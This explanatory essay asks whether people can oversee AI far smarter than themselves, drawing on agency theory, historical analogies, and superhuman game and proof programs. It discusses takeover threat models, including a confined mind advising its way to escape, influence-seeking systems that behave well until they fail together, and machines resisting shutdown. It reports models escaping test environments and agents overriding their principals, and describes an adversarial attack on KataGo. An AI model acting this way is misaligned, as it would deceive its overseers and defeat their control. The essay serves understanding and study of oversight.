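# Overseeing AI Much Smarter Than People When There Is No Experience to Go On

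## What does it mean to say that people have no experience with minds smarter than their own?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the word superintelligence for a system that would greatly exceed the best human performance in nearly all kinds of thinking. No such system exists yet, and nobody has shown how people could supervise one. On 8 October 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks (programs that learn from examples, with a structure loosely like the brain's) underlies today's AI, won the Nobel Prize in Physics and explained his unease. He told The Washington Post that people have no experience of what it is like "to have things smarter than us", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity*. Firstpost reports that he made a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, when machines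 outdid people in strength, whereas now they would outdo people in intellect. Two centuries of practice with engines stronger than people is of limited help here, because the people operating them still did all the thinking.

By August 2026 this had led Hinton to doubt that people can keep control of AI systems "in the simple way of just outthinking them", as Egan reports in *Godfather of AI*, a CNN article from a conference in Las Vegas.

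Neither remark is a prediction of disaster. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton calls it crazy to say that all will be fine and equally crazy to say that machines will inevitably take over. He guessed at the time that there was an even chance AI would overtake people in four to nineteen years. He states his uncertainty most plainly in his *Banquet speech* (2024): "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." He has also put the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, a figure that Egan repeats. That number is probably best read as a measure of his worry, since there are no past cases to base it on.

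The question is no longer remote. As of December 2026, AI systems carry out long tasks with little supervision and have proved famous conjectures that had defeated mathematicians. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, disclosed that some of their models had escaped closed test environments and broken into other systems. Meta reported a similar case in August. PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026) reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents were involved.

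### Earlier forms of the idea

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, discussed machines smarter than people in two radio talks in 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), broadcast by the BBC on 15 May, he supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but he still found the prospect of such machines humbling. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), from about the same date, he dropped that reassurance and said that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control".

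The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine that surpassed people in all intellectual activities could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that the better machine could do the same. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would be learning how to control the machine from the machine itself, after they had built it, and would already need to trust what it told them.

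Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought people would be unable to predict what happens once superhuman intelligence arrives. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes its arrival as a point "where our models must be discarded". Vinge also doubted that people could keep such a system locked up. He compared it to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. In ten years, the masters would do only as much thinking as the prisoner does in about five minutes. Sooner or later, the prisoner would offer them helpful advice that also led to the prisoner's escape.

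In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom put this worry in academic form in his book *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) summarises it, Bostrom treats control as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal gives an agent a task and wants some assurance that the agent will serve the principal's interests. He sorts the possible assurances into limits on what the AI system can do and attempts to shape its goals.

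The best-known comparison comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he writes that the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally gave rise to the human line some ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future except the one people allow them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice was never in the hands of chimpanzees, and one can dispute whether intelligence is the best explanation of human dominance. The comparison illustrates what people could lose, but it is not an example of failed oversight, because gorillas never designed, tested or supervised human beings, or set them to work.

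### Smarter in general, and better at one task

Pocket calculators beat everyone at arithmetic and have caused no trouble, but that doesn't show that superintelligence would be safe. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, lists the calculator argument among those that hardly merit refutation. A calculator's user chooses the sum, knows what the figures stand for, notices implausible results, and decides what to do with the answer. People supervise a narrow machine using the abilities it lacks, and a superintelligence would lack very few of them. This is why Bostrom's definition requires a system to outperform the best human minds across many general domains. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture largely hostile to Bostrom, agrees that chess programs would already qualify without the "many domains" requirement.

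Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, argues that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, but that would not protect chimpanzees from people.

The reply counters Kelly's conclusion but not his premise, which Russell himself later relied on. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls a single scale of intelligence "completely inapplicable" to machines. A search engine, for example, remembers well but cannot plan, and a chess program is the reverse. He concludes that there will be no single moment at which AI overtakes people. One should therefore measure the capability gap separately for each task. This gap is how much more able a system is than its overseer, the person or weaker AI that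 judges its work. A system might be far better than its overseer at programming but still worse at judging the mood of a room. People would then encounter superior machines in one kind of work at a time, which gives them at least some opportunity to learn.

Gaps in intelligence also differ in kind. Vinge distinguished a mind that only runs faster than a human one from a mind that is better in some deeper way, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. An overseer could in principle slow down a mind that is only faster, or read its work at leisure, but extra time would not help an overseer in the dog's position.

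Three more terms need defining because writers use them loosely. Oversight is watching and judging what a system does, with the ability to correct it. Control is people's ability to direct, restrict or stop a system even if it would act otherwise. Alignment is the fit between a system's aims and what the people responsible for it intend. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) distinguishes control from alignment in roughly this way, whereas *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that "control problem" often covers both. A well-aligned system might do no harm even if it is far beyond anyone's control, while a badly aligned one might do no harm because it is confined. People would use oversight to find out which of the two they had. Hinton's remark about outthinking concerns control. He is less gloomy about alignment, and has suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI.

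### What kind of experience is missing

"Experience" is a loose word, and the claim that people have none changes with what a speaker means by it.

Experience can mean a record of past cases. Insurers price fire cover using decades of data on fires, but no such record exists for superintelligences. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) states that there seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely. That is true, but nobody has seen people try to control a superintelligence and fail either, so the lack of cases supports neither conclusion. Russell mocks the same inference made in the opposite direction, that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have.

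Experience can also mean practice, the chance to try something, get it wrong and do better. Nobody had walked on the Moon before July 1969, so the astronauts had no past case to study. But they had a great deal of practice, because engineers had rehearsed most stages of the trip on earlier flights. This kind of practice requires trials that resemble the real thing and failures that people survive, and either might be missing with superintelligence.

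Another kind of experience is that of someone who can make sense of what they see. A beginner watching a grandmaster's game sees every move but still could not point to the mistake. In his Nobel Prize interview, Hinton denies that the builders of a system are better placed than the beginner. Engineers write the program that sets how a neural network learns, but what the network then learns comes from the data and is "not something that anybody programmed". MIT Sloan also quotes him on systems much smarter than people, which would be very good at manipulation: "You won't realize what's going on." Overseers could then draw the wrong lesson from years of smooth operation, since a record of undetected bad behaviour would look the same as a record of good behaviour.

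The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A good historical analogy might substitute for missing cases, and a slow, staged introduction might give people the practice they lack, but neither would help much if the overseer cannot tell good work from bad.

### The argument in steps

Put together, these points make an argument that Hinton has not set out formally but that seems to lie behind his remarks:

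1. People have no relevant precedent. They have never overseen a system more intelligent than themselves in nearly all kinds of thinking, and no other case comes close enough to serve instead.
2. What people learn from weaker systems may not carry over to much stronger ones.
3. People cannot judge directly what they do not understand, and they would not understand much of what a superintelligence does.
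4. A mistake may be irreversible.
5. So people cannot rely on ordinary oversight, in which they look at what a system does, judge it by their own lights and correct it when it goes wrong.

The conclusion is modest, since oversight might still work, just as a bridge nobody has inspected might hold. *On Controllability of AI* goes much further, claiming that "Whoever is more intelligent will be in control." That requires the extra and doubtful premise that intelligence alone determines who controls whom. A locked door has no intelligence and can still hold a clever prisoner. Vinge's prisoner gets out because the masters take the advice, and the five steps call into question people's ability to judge what the system offers.

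Whether Premise 1 is true depends on how similar a case must be to count as a precedent. Hinton accepts only one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. Cases in which people controlled agents that knew more than they did could count against his view, as could the record of machines that already surpass people in a single field.

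Premise 2 depends on whether tests on weaker systems show how stronger ones will behave. Vinge makes the extreme claim that all models must be discarded, but the argument needs only one important change in behaviour that the tests failed to predict.

Premise 3 depends mostly on the word "directly", since people rely every day on work they cannot follow and judge it by watching results or asking for a second opinion. So it matters what an observer can know in advance about a smarter mind, how well weaker judges supervise stronger systems in experiments, and whether trust can pass up a chain in which each trusted system checks a somewhat stronger one. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* treats the first question as a well-known problem in the theory of knowledge, that of whether anyone can know the ways of the omniscient. This framing makes the problem harder than it needs to be, because a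 superintelligence would fall well short of omniscience.

Experts disagree most clearly about premise 4. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones, and the two camps seldom disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they usually have in the past. Yampolskiy replies that existential risks allow no second chance. If LeCun is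 right, people can gain the experience they lack by making mistakes, and it matters whether limits on capability and pace would give them time to do so.

The four premises lead to catastrophe only if the system also pursues something that people would want to stop. Wilks complains that Bostrom never explains where hostile values would come from. Russell replies in effect that a machine doesn't need to be hostile, because it would fail at almost any objective if somebody switched it off, and so has a reason to prevent that. The argument also doesn't require machines to have an inner life. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in 2026 that language models are "interactive fiction" and not beings, Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, suggested that the problem would be much less urgent if Marcus were right. That seems mistaken, because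 a chess program can win whether or not it experiences anything, and knowing that it doesn't would not help its opponent. The more serious way to resist the conclusion is to accept that people will lose any contest of wits with the system and ask whether engineers could build one that never ends up in such a contest.

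## Have people ever controlled agents that knew more than they did?

Hinton tends to phrase his claim about missing precedents as a question. According to the British radio station LBC, he asked how many examples people know of "more intelligent things being controlled by much less intelligent things". He accepts one example himself, a baby controlling its mother, which he called "the only model we have" in Las Vegas in August 2025, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*.

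Most of the obvious examples don't involve agents much smarter than the people overseeing them. Parliaments give orders to generals and patients hire surgeons, but nobody thinks the gap in either case is as wide as the one between an adult and an infant. The examples also differ in the kind of gap they involve. A gap in knowledge closes once somebody explains the facts. A gap in skill takes years of practice to close, though an outsider can often recognise good results without any practice. A gap in general intelligence, meaning the capacity to work out new things in almost any field, may remain however patient the explanation. Often, something other than the person nominally in charge does the controlling.

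### The mother and her baby

A mother is better than her newborn at nearly every kind of thinking, and the gap is about as wide as any between people, yet the baby can still get her out of bed at night. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton explained that a mother responds because she cannot tolerate the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and, most importantly, she really cares about it.

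A baby has hardly any control over its mother. It can summon her by crying, but it did not choose her, does not check what she does, and could not tell a good decision of hers from a bad one. She decides what it eats, and she can have it vaccinated while it screams. The baby does well because of what its mother wants, which makes this a case of alignment more than of control. Hinton comes close to saying so himself when he favours AI that people could not dismiss, which would mean giving up control on purpose. TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, reports that he would rather have AI mothers than AI assistants, since people can dismiss an assistant but "you can't fire your mother".

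Mothers' care for their infants is also a product of natural selection. Infants whose mothers neglected them mostly died, and after a vast number of generations most mothers do not neglect their infants. Each time a mother failed, a child died but the species survived. All this selection took place before any particular baby was born, whereas people building a first superintelligence would have no such history to rely on.

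Even then, some mothers harm their children, and the child depends on other adults, such as relatives, neighbours or the police, to step in. Hinton applies this to AI as well. He told Zhao that it would take other AI mothers to restrain a rogue one, and that human oversight alone would not be enough.

The article in TechCentral.ie calls the comparison sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as feminine. That is a fair complaint about the wording, but a devoted father would serve equally well as a precedent. More seriously, the article argues that the metaphor does "emotional work" in place of a satisfying engineering answer. Knowing that evolution produced caring mothers does not tell anyone how to produce a caring machine, a design question discussed later. But the example does show that the weaker party can do well despite a very large gap in general intelligence, so any argument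 that the gap alone must be fatal is wrong.

Strictly speaking, Hinton's "only" is too strong. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only inside cats, makes infected rats less afraid of cats, and a rat is much more intelligent than a single cell. But the parasite's influence over the rat also comes from natural selection, so the example offers little comfort to people who hope to supervise something by watching it and thinking about what it does.

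### Surgeons, spies and child kings

Adults often hand work to people who know more than they do. A heart surgery patient has less medical knowledge and skill than the surgeon, but may well be more intelligent. The patient can refuse the operation, and will notice afterwards if it went badly wrong. For nearly everything else that keeps the surgeon careful, the patient depends on other surgeons, who can follow the operation. They decide who may practise, review unexpected deaths and give evidence in court.

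The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a harder case. General Leslie Groves of the US Army directed physicists who understood the work far better than he did, some of them exceptionally clever. The army controlled the money and the sites, and it read the scientists' mail. The project produced the bomb, but neither the army nor the physicists noticed that one of their colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs, was passing the design to the Soviet Union. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had deciphered wartime Soviet messages that pointed to him. He did not know about this evidence and could not alter it, which makes the case an encouraging precedent for oversight, although the discovery came years too late to protect the secret.

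Child monarchs are examples of rulers who had less general ability than the people who served them. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was almost nine months old. His uncle Humphrey, duke of Gloucester, wanted to govern as regent, but the lords refused him full powers, ran the country through a council, and let the king take over in 1437. Edward V became king in 1483 at twelve, with a much smaller gap in ability between him and his advisers. His uncle Richard became protector and arrested or executed the men who might have stopped him. Richard took the crown within three months, and nobody saw Edward again after that summer.

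The younger and more helpless king was safer because other adults could refuse his uncle. They were as shrewd as the uncle and had their own reasons to be wary of him. If these count as cases of the less able controlling the more able, they worked because the more able people were controlling each other.

### What it costs to keep an agent honest

Economists study such principal-agent problems in agency theory. The problems arise because the two sides have different interests and the principal cannot see everything that matters. Economists call it hidden information when the agent knows something the principal does not, such as whether a car needs the repair that the mechanic recommends, and hidden action when the principal cannot observe what the agent does, such as whether the night watchman stays awake. The principal can monitor the agent, which costs money and catches only some of what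 goes on, and reward or penalize the agent based on the results.

To deter cheating, the penalty has to be at least the gain from cheating divided by the chance of discovery. Suppose an agent gains 10 by cheating, keeps it even if caught, and faces a penalty of 40 if the principal finds out. The expected penalty is 40 times the chance of discovery, so it reaches 10 only if the principal catches at least 25 percent of cheating. If the work becomes harder to follow and the chance of discovery falls to 10 percent, the penalty must rise to 100 to have the same effect, and at 1 percent it must be 1,000.

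This assumes that the principal never punishes an honest agent by mistake, but an overseer who struggles to follow the work will. Such mistakes raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. Suppose the principal punishes 10 percent of cheats and 8 percent of honest agents. Cheating then adds only two percentage points to the risk of punishment, and the penalty has to reach 500. If the two rates are equal, no penalty, however large, gives the agent a reason to be honest. The beginner at the grandmaster's game is in this position, with nothing to base a reward on.

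Penalties are also limited, since nobody can take from an agent more than the agent has. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by cheating, the most it can be fined is 40, the chance of discovery is 10 percent and the principal makes no false accusations. The expected fine is then only 4. The principal can raise the expected loss from cheating to 10 by promising a bonus of 60 that the agent forfeits on discovery, because a 10 percent chance of losing 60 adds 6. An honest agent now collects 60, six times what it could have gained by cheating. Economists call this surplus an agency rent. Paying it can still make sense if the cheating would have cost the principal far more than it gained the agent.

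An AI system may have no use for money, but the same reasoning applies to anything it would rather not lose, such as computing power or the chance to keep running. Developers can also shape what the agent wants, which employers cannot do. If that worked perfectly, the agent would gain nothing from cheating, so developers would not need to deter it.

Whatever numbers are chosen, the arithmetic applies only to acts that the principal has thought of. In an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, people ask a machine to undo the acidification of the oceans, and it devises a catalyst that does so quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. No contract would have forbidden this, because nobody drafting it would have imagined the reaction. Monitoring would easily have detected the loss of oxygen, but too late to prevent people from suffocating.

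### Do smarter agents cost their principals more?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks agency theory gives grounds for calm. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) responds to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a gradual loss of control. In Christiano's account, machine learning is much better at pursuing goals that people can measure than at pursuing what they want. Companies maximise profit, at first by serving customers and later by manipulating them. Investors' advisers persuade them that their money has done some good. Some systems come to seek influence, because systems that do so spread, and they behave well as long as this gains them more influence. Eventually too many of them fail at the same time for people to recover.

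Hanson sees this as a case of agents taking advantage of principals, a subject on which he counted some 234,000 academic papers. He accepts that agents earn rents and that principals often get less of what they want than a perfect agent would deliver, which he calls agency failure. But he expects both to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If agents waste or pocket a tenth of a project's value, the principal keeps 90 from a project worth 100 and 900 from one worth 1,000. Cleverer agents would leave people worse off than before only if the losses grew more than the gains, and Hanson knows of no support for that in the literature. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, "and thus infinitely smart", and still typically find that losses are limited and modest.

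Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who has to hire people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects that the child does better by choosing cleverer advisers, and also does better when the whole pool of advisers gets cleverer.

The murder of Edward V, who was twelve, does not refute a claim about averages, and plenty of child monarchs kept their thrones. But the history suggests that an adviser's cleverness helps a child monarch if other people can restrain the adviser, and may be deadly otherwise. Hanson's claim that smarter agents are no more troublesome holds "all else equal", and all else would not be equal with a superintelligence. He lists several things that make agency relations harder, including actions hidden from both the principal and rival agents, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate. A large capability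 gap would probably make hidden actions more of a problem by lowering the chance of discovery in the example above. If the system ran as many copies of one program, coordination might also be easier.

The assumption of perfect rationality also helps Hanson less than it seems to, because in most of these models the principal is perfectly rational too. Both sides know every action the agent could take and can work out its consequences. The agent's advantage is knowing a few facts that the principal cannot observe, so there is no capability gap. Economists have published very few models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. When they make one side less able, it is usually the agent, such as a customer who misunderstands a contract that a large firm drafted.

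Adding the missing feature to the models would not settle the question. If a modeller assumes that the agent has a disastrous option the principal doesn't know about, the principal will fare badly in the model, but only because of that assumption. People want to know whether such options exist and whether they would overlook them, and they can't learn either from the mathematics. The models are also brittle, because a small change in what the principal can observe, or in how effort turns into results, can turn the best contract into a bad one. A reassuring result about salesmen therefore does not carry over to a new kind of agent.

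Most of the theory also assumes a court that enforces whatever the parties have agreed. Edward V had an excellent legal claim to the throne but nobody to enforce it. If AI systems about as able as people broke their terms, somebody would notice, and people would probably stop using them once they found they could not enforce those terms. This is much less certain for a system that can hide a breach or has made itself too useful to switch off.

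Christiano does not think his scenario requires unusually large rents. The systems might earn ordinary rents and do harm later with the influence they had built up. Agency theory mostly measures what an agent extracts from the job, not what happens afterwards. But an agent can do harm that has nothing to do with being overpaid. In 1984, two bodyguards of Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India, shot her with the weapons they carried to protect her.

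Hanson is not persuaded by objections of this sort. He replies that anyone can complain that a theory makes unrealistic assumptions, and that the complaint would count equally against theory in every field. Real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, he argues, so if that usually led to disaster, economists would have had good reason to study it. He thinks the burden of argument is on those who say that AI is radically different from the cases in the literature.

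Hanson has a point about ordinary business, where unawareness is common and most firms survive it, but some do not. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore for Barings, a London bank more than two centuries old, hid his losses in an account that his managers never properly examined, and he ran the office that recorded his trades. The losses reached £827 million and the bank collapsed in February 1995. Leeson did not need to be cleverer than his managers, which supports Hanson's view that intelligence is not what usually makes agents dangerous. But Barings, the principal, lost everything, and the financial system survived only because Barings was one bank among many.

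It seems fair to ask people who predict catastrophe for more than a list of what the models leave out. But the literature hardly ever includes a capability gap, so it can't be evidence that such gaps are harmless. While that question is open, the burden of argument depends on what someone proposes to do. For example, a person who wants to hand a power grid to a superintelligence needs a better argument than that nobody has modelled a disaster.

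Hanson also argued that it was too early to worry, as it would have been too early to worry about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. That argument has dated quickly. A comment under his post describes an early attempt by Phelps and Ranson, in 2023, to gather evidence instead of relying on theory. Shopping agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online task. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more finely to who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its training. Two models are too few to show a trend, but they do show that the conflict of interest that agency theory describes can occur in machines.

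### Power that does not come from intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject how Hinton frames his question. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters about a technology. In their view, human power has always come from tools and from institutions that let people act together, rather than from unaided brains. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, quotes their complaint that reliance on "the slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence has clouded thinking about advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor propose discussing capability and power separately.

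On this view, an AI system should be compared with people equipped with AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the machine is the more intelligent of the two. They expect control to stay mostly with people and organisations, and a growing part of human work to consist of directing and controlling AI. They think having a person approve every action would soon turn into rubber-stamping, so they have in mind a wider range of methods, including the familiar security rule that a program should get only the access it needs for its task. They also expect time to prepare. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products built with it and from the slower spread of those products, and points to a big gap between models and products.

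Kapoor and Narayanan offer a precedent in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They observe that programs for finding security flaws in software have been superhuman for years. These tools search on a scale that no person can match, and anyone can download them. Because defenders adopted them and had better access to their own systems than attackers did, the tools ended up making software safer. For a time teenagers could bring down some of the largest sites on the internet, but institutions coped with the disruption without any extraordinary powers.

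The gap in that case was in skill at a single task, and the tool had no plans of its own. People chose where to point it and what to do with the results. So the case supports the view that societies can adapt when people get much stronger tools, but it is little evidence about whether they could control an agent that chooses its own targets. The same doubt applies to the comparison between AI and people with AI. A minister with a brilliant adviser is more capable than the adviser alone only as long as the adviser gives honest advice. Counting the AI's abilities on the human side assumes that people already control it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, makes a related criticism. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier tools or controllable without technical breakthroughs.

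Patel (2026) draws the same distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on technology, had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. Someone asked whether that would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel accepted the objection, and adds that by this definition Stalin would rank first in all of history. He now thinks that power mostly comes from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together. On this view, physicists can be very intelligent without running the world, and training a system to be excellent at programming does not do much to make it powerful.

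Clever people have often taken orders from less clever ones, which is a difficulty for anyone who argues, as *On Controllability of AI* does, that superior intelligence leads to control. But Patel also notes that the pattern is different for groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. The peoples it conquered were no less intelligent, but Britain's advantage in technology and organisation was enough to conquer them. A reader of Patel's essay adds that AI systems may resemble groups more than individuals. The people who are good at physics are usually not the ones who are good at politics, and whoever can bring them together ends up in charge. Thousands of near-identical copies of one system, with both talents and the same goals, would not need anyone to bring them together.

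### Would people get a chance to step in?

If power comes from institutions, people should have many occasions to withhold it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this reasoning as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. The argument is that before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and then fail to shut it down. At each point they could decide otherwise. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the simplest version, "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, though mainly about malicious users.

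Swoboda and colleagues think that the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are weak. By definition, such a system outperforms people at persuasion, planning and hacking as well as mathematics. It could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. It might also become so entangled with electricity and payment networks that shutting it down would do serious damage. They find the checkpoint before construction more promising, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

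One of the checkpoints rests on a doubtful idea. Being necessary to something more intelligent may keep people alive, but it does not put them in control. Some critics of the worry about extinction argue that a superintelligence would preserve people because it needed them to supply energy and chips, much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen. But people still decide which forests to clear, even though they depend on plants.

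The reply by Swoboda and colleagues depends heavily on a definition, however. A system that is better than any human at persuasion may still fail to persuade people, just as the best salesman in the world fails to make most sales. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, several checkpoints would hold against a system that was superhuman in most other ways. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales points out another gap in the reasoning. Most discussion of a takeover tries to show that AI systems could gain vast power, but showing that people would lose theirs as a result requires a separate argument.

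How much safety the checkpoints provide depends on whether they can fail together. Suppose there are five, and each has an even chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is one in 32, or about 3 percent. If they all depend on the same thing, such as officials noticing when the system deceives them, they fail together, and the chance that all five fail is 50 percent. These numbers are only for illustration, but they show why both sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same list. If one committee already reads the system's reports, a physical lock on a laboratory adds a second checkpoint, but another committee reading the same reports may add little.

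The human cases suggest that a checkpoint's independence depends on who controls the evidence and who reviews it. Fuchs could not tamper with the deciphered messages. Humphrey faced lords who could follow his reasoning and did not want him to succeed. Leeson kept his own records, and there was nobody in Singapore to contradict them. People have often controlled agents who knew more than they did, so premise 1 is false if it means that the better-informed party always gets its way. But a narrower form of the premise holds, because where the gap in knowledge was wide and the control was real, someone on the agent's own level helped exercise it, and no human would be on a superintelligence's level. Only other AI systems could fill that role, and people would first have to find some way of trusting them.

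## What have machines that already surpass people in one field taught us?

For almost thirty years, people have dealt with machines that outplay them. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. In 2026 mathematicians found themselves in a similar position. These systems have given people practice in deciding what to do with an answer they could not have found themselves, which an overseer of a stronger system would have to do all the time. But each system surpasses people only in a limited kind of work, so none of them is a precedent for a superintelligence.

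### What players learned from programs that beat them

At first, people could improve on a chess program's play. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against a field that included grandmasters who also used programs, largely because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust. Programs have since become so strong that a player who overrules one usually ends up with a worse move. Narayanan and Kapoor want to compare AI systems with people who are using AI, but chess suggests that those people can end up contributing almost nothing.

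Players have also learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, then rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than earlier novelties. Some of the improvement may only be growing agreement with the kind of program that did the grading, but that agreement is still a reasonable measure of skill because such programs consistently beat human players.

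In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind tried to teach people chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had learned the game by playing against itself. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers searched those numbers for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from the ones it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and if human games did not already account for it. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles built around these patterns and studied AlphaZero's answers, and all four did better on new puzzles of the same kind.

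The study had only four players, and some of their gain may have come from practice. The correct answer to each puzzle was the move AlphaZero would play, so a grandmaster could have scored well by learning to imitate the program without understanding it. The researchers had also discarded every idea that their student program could not learn. The study therefore shows that people could learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but not how much more they could learn.

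### A superhuman Go program that an amateur can beat

A superhuman Go program had already been beaten when Hinton predicted in 2026, as Lichtenberg reports, that nobody would ever beat AI at Go or chess again. KataGo is a free program that plays far above human level. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a frozen copy of it. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games, even when KataGo had enough computing time per move to play at superhuman strength. The winning program was otherwise a terrible Go player, and amateurs beat it easily.

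The attacker won by letting KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then slowly surrounding the ring of KataGo stones from outside. KataGo did not react until it was too late, although a decent club player would have seen the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

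The flaw was hard to repair, even though researchers knew exactly what was wrong, the rules of Go fit on a page, and they could play as many games as they liked. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, and in 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair. They also tested two others, repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different neural network design. Some of the repairs stopped the known attack, but none stopped a newly trained attacker, which usually won with another version of the ring.

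Such a weak player's win is encouraging for anyone who hopes to control a stronger system. But the attacker had practised on an opponent that could not learn from its defeats, and people might not get that chance with a system that noticed what they were doing. The result is worse news for oversight, because KataGo had played millions of games without revealing the weakness, and its users had good reason to think that a program that beat all the professionals could count the stones around a ring.

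### Accepting a proof that nobody has read

De Toffoli and Duede's *After Math* (2026) reports that after OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison leaves out that a chess player who doubts a strange move can play on and see who wins, whereas mathematicians have traditionally checked whether a proof is right by reading it.

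Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, offers another way to check work. Every step in a Lean proof must follow from a definition, an earlier result or a basic rule of logic. To use the fact that 7 is prime, for example, the author has to derive it or cite a theorem from which it follows. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails. People have to trust the kernel, but not whoever wrote the proof. Writing proofs this way used to be so laborious that few people did it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work. AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

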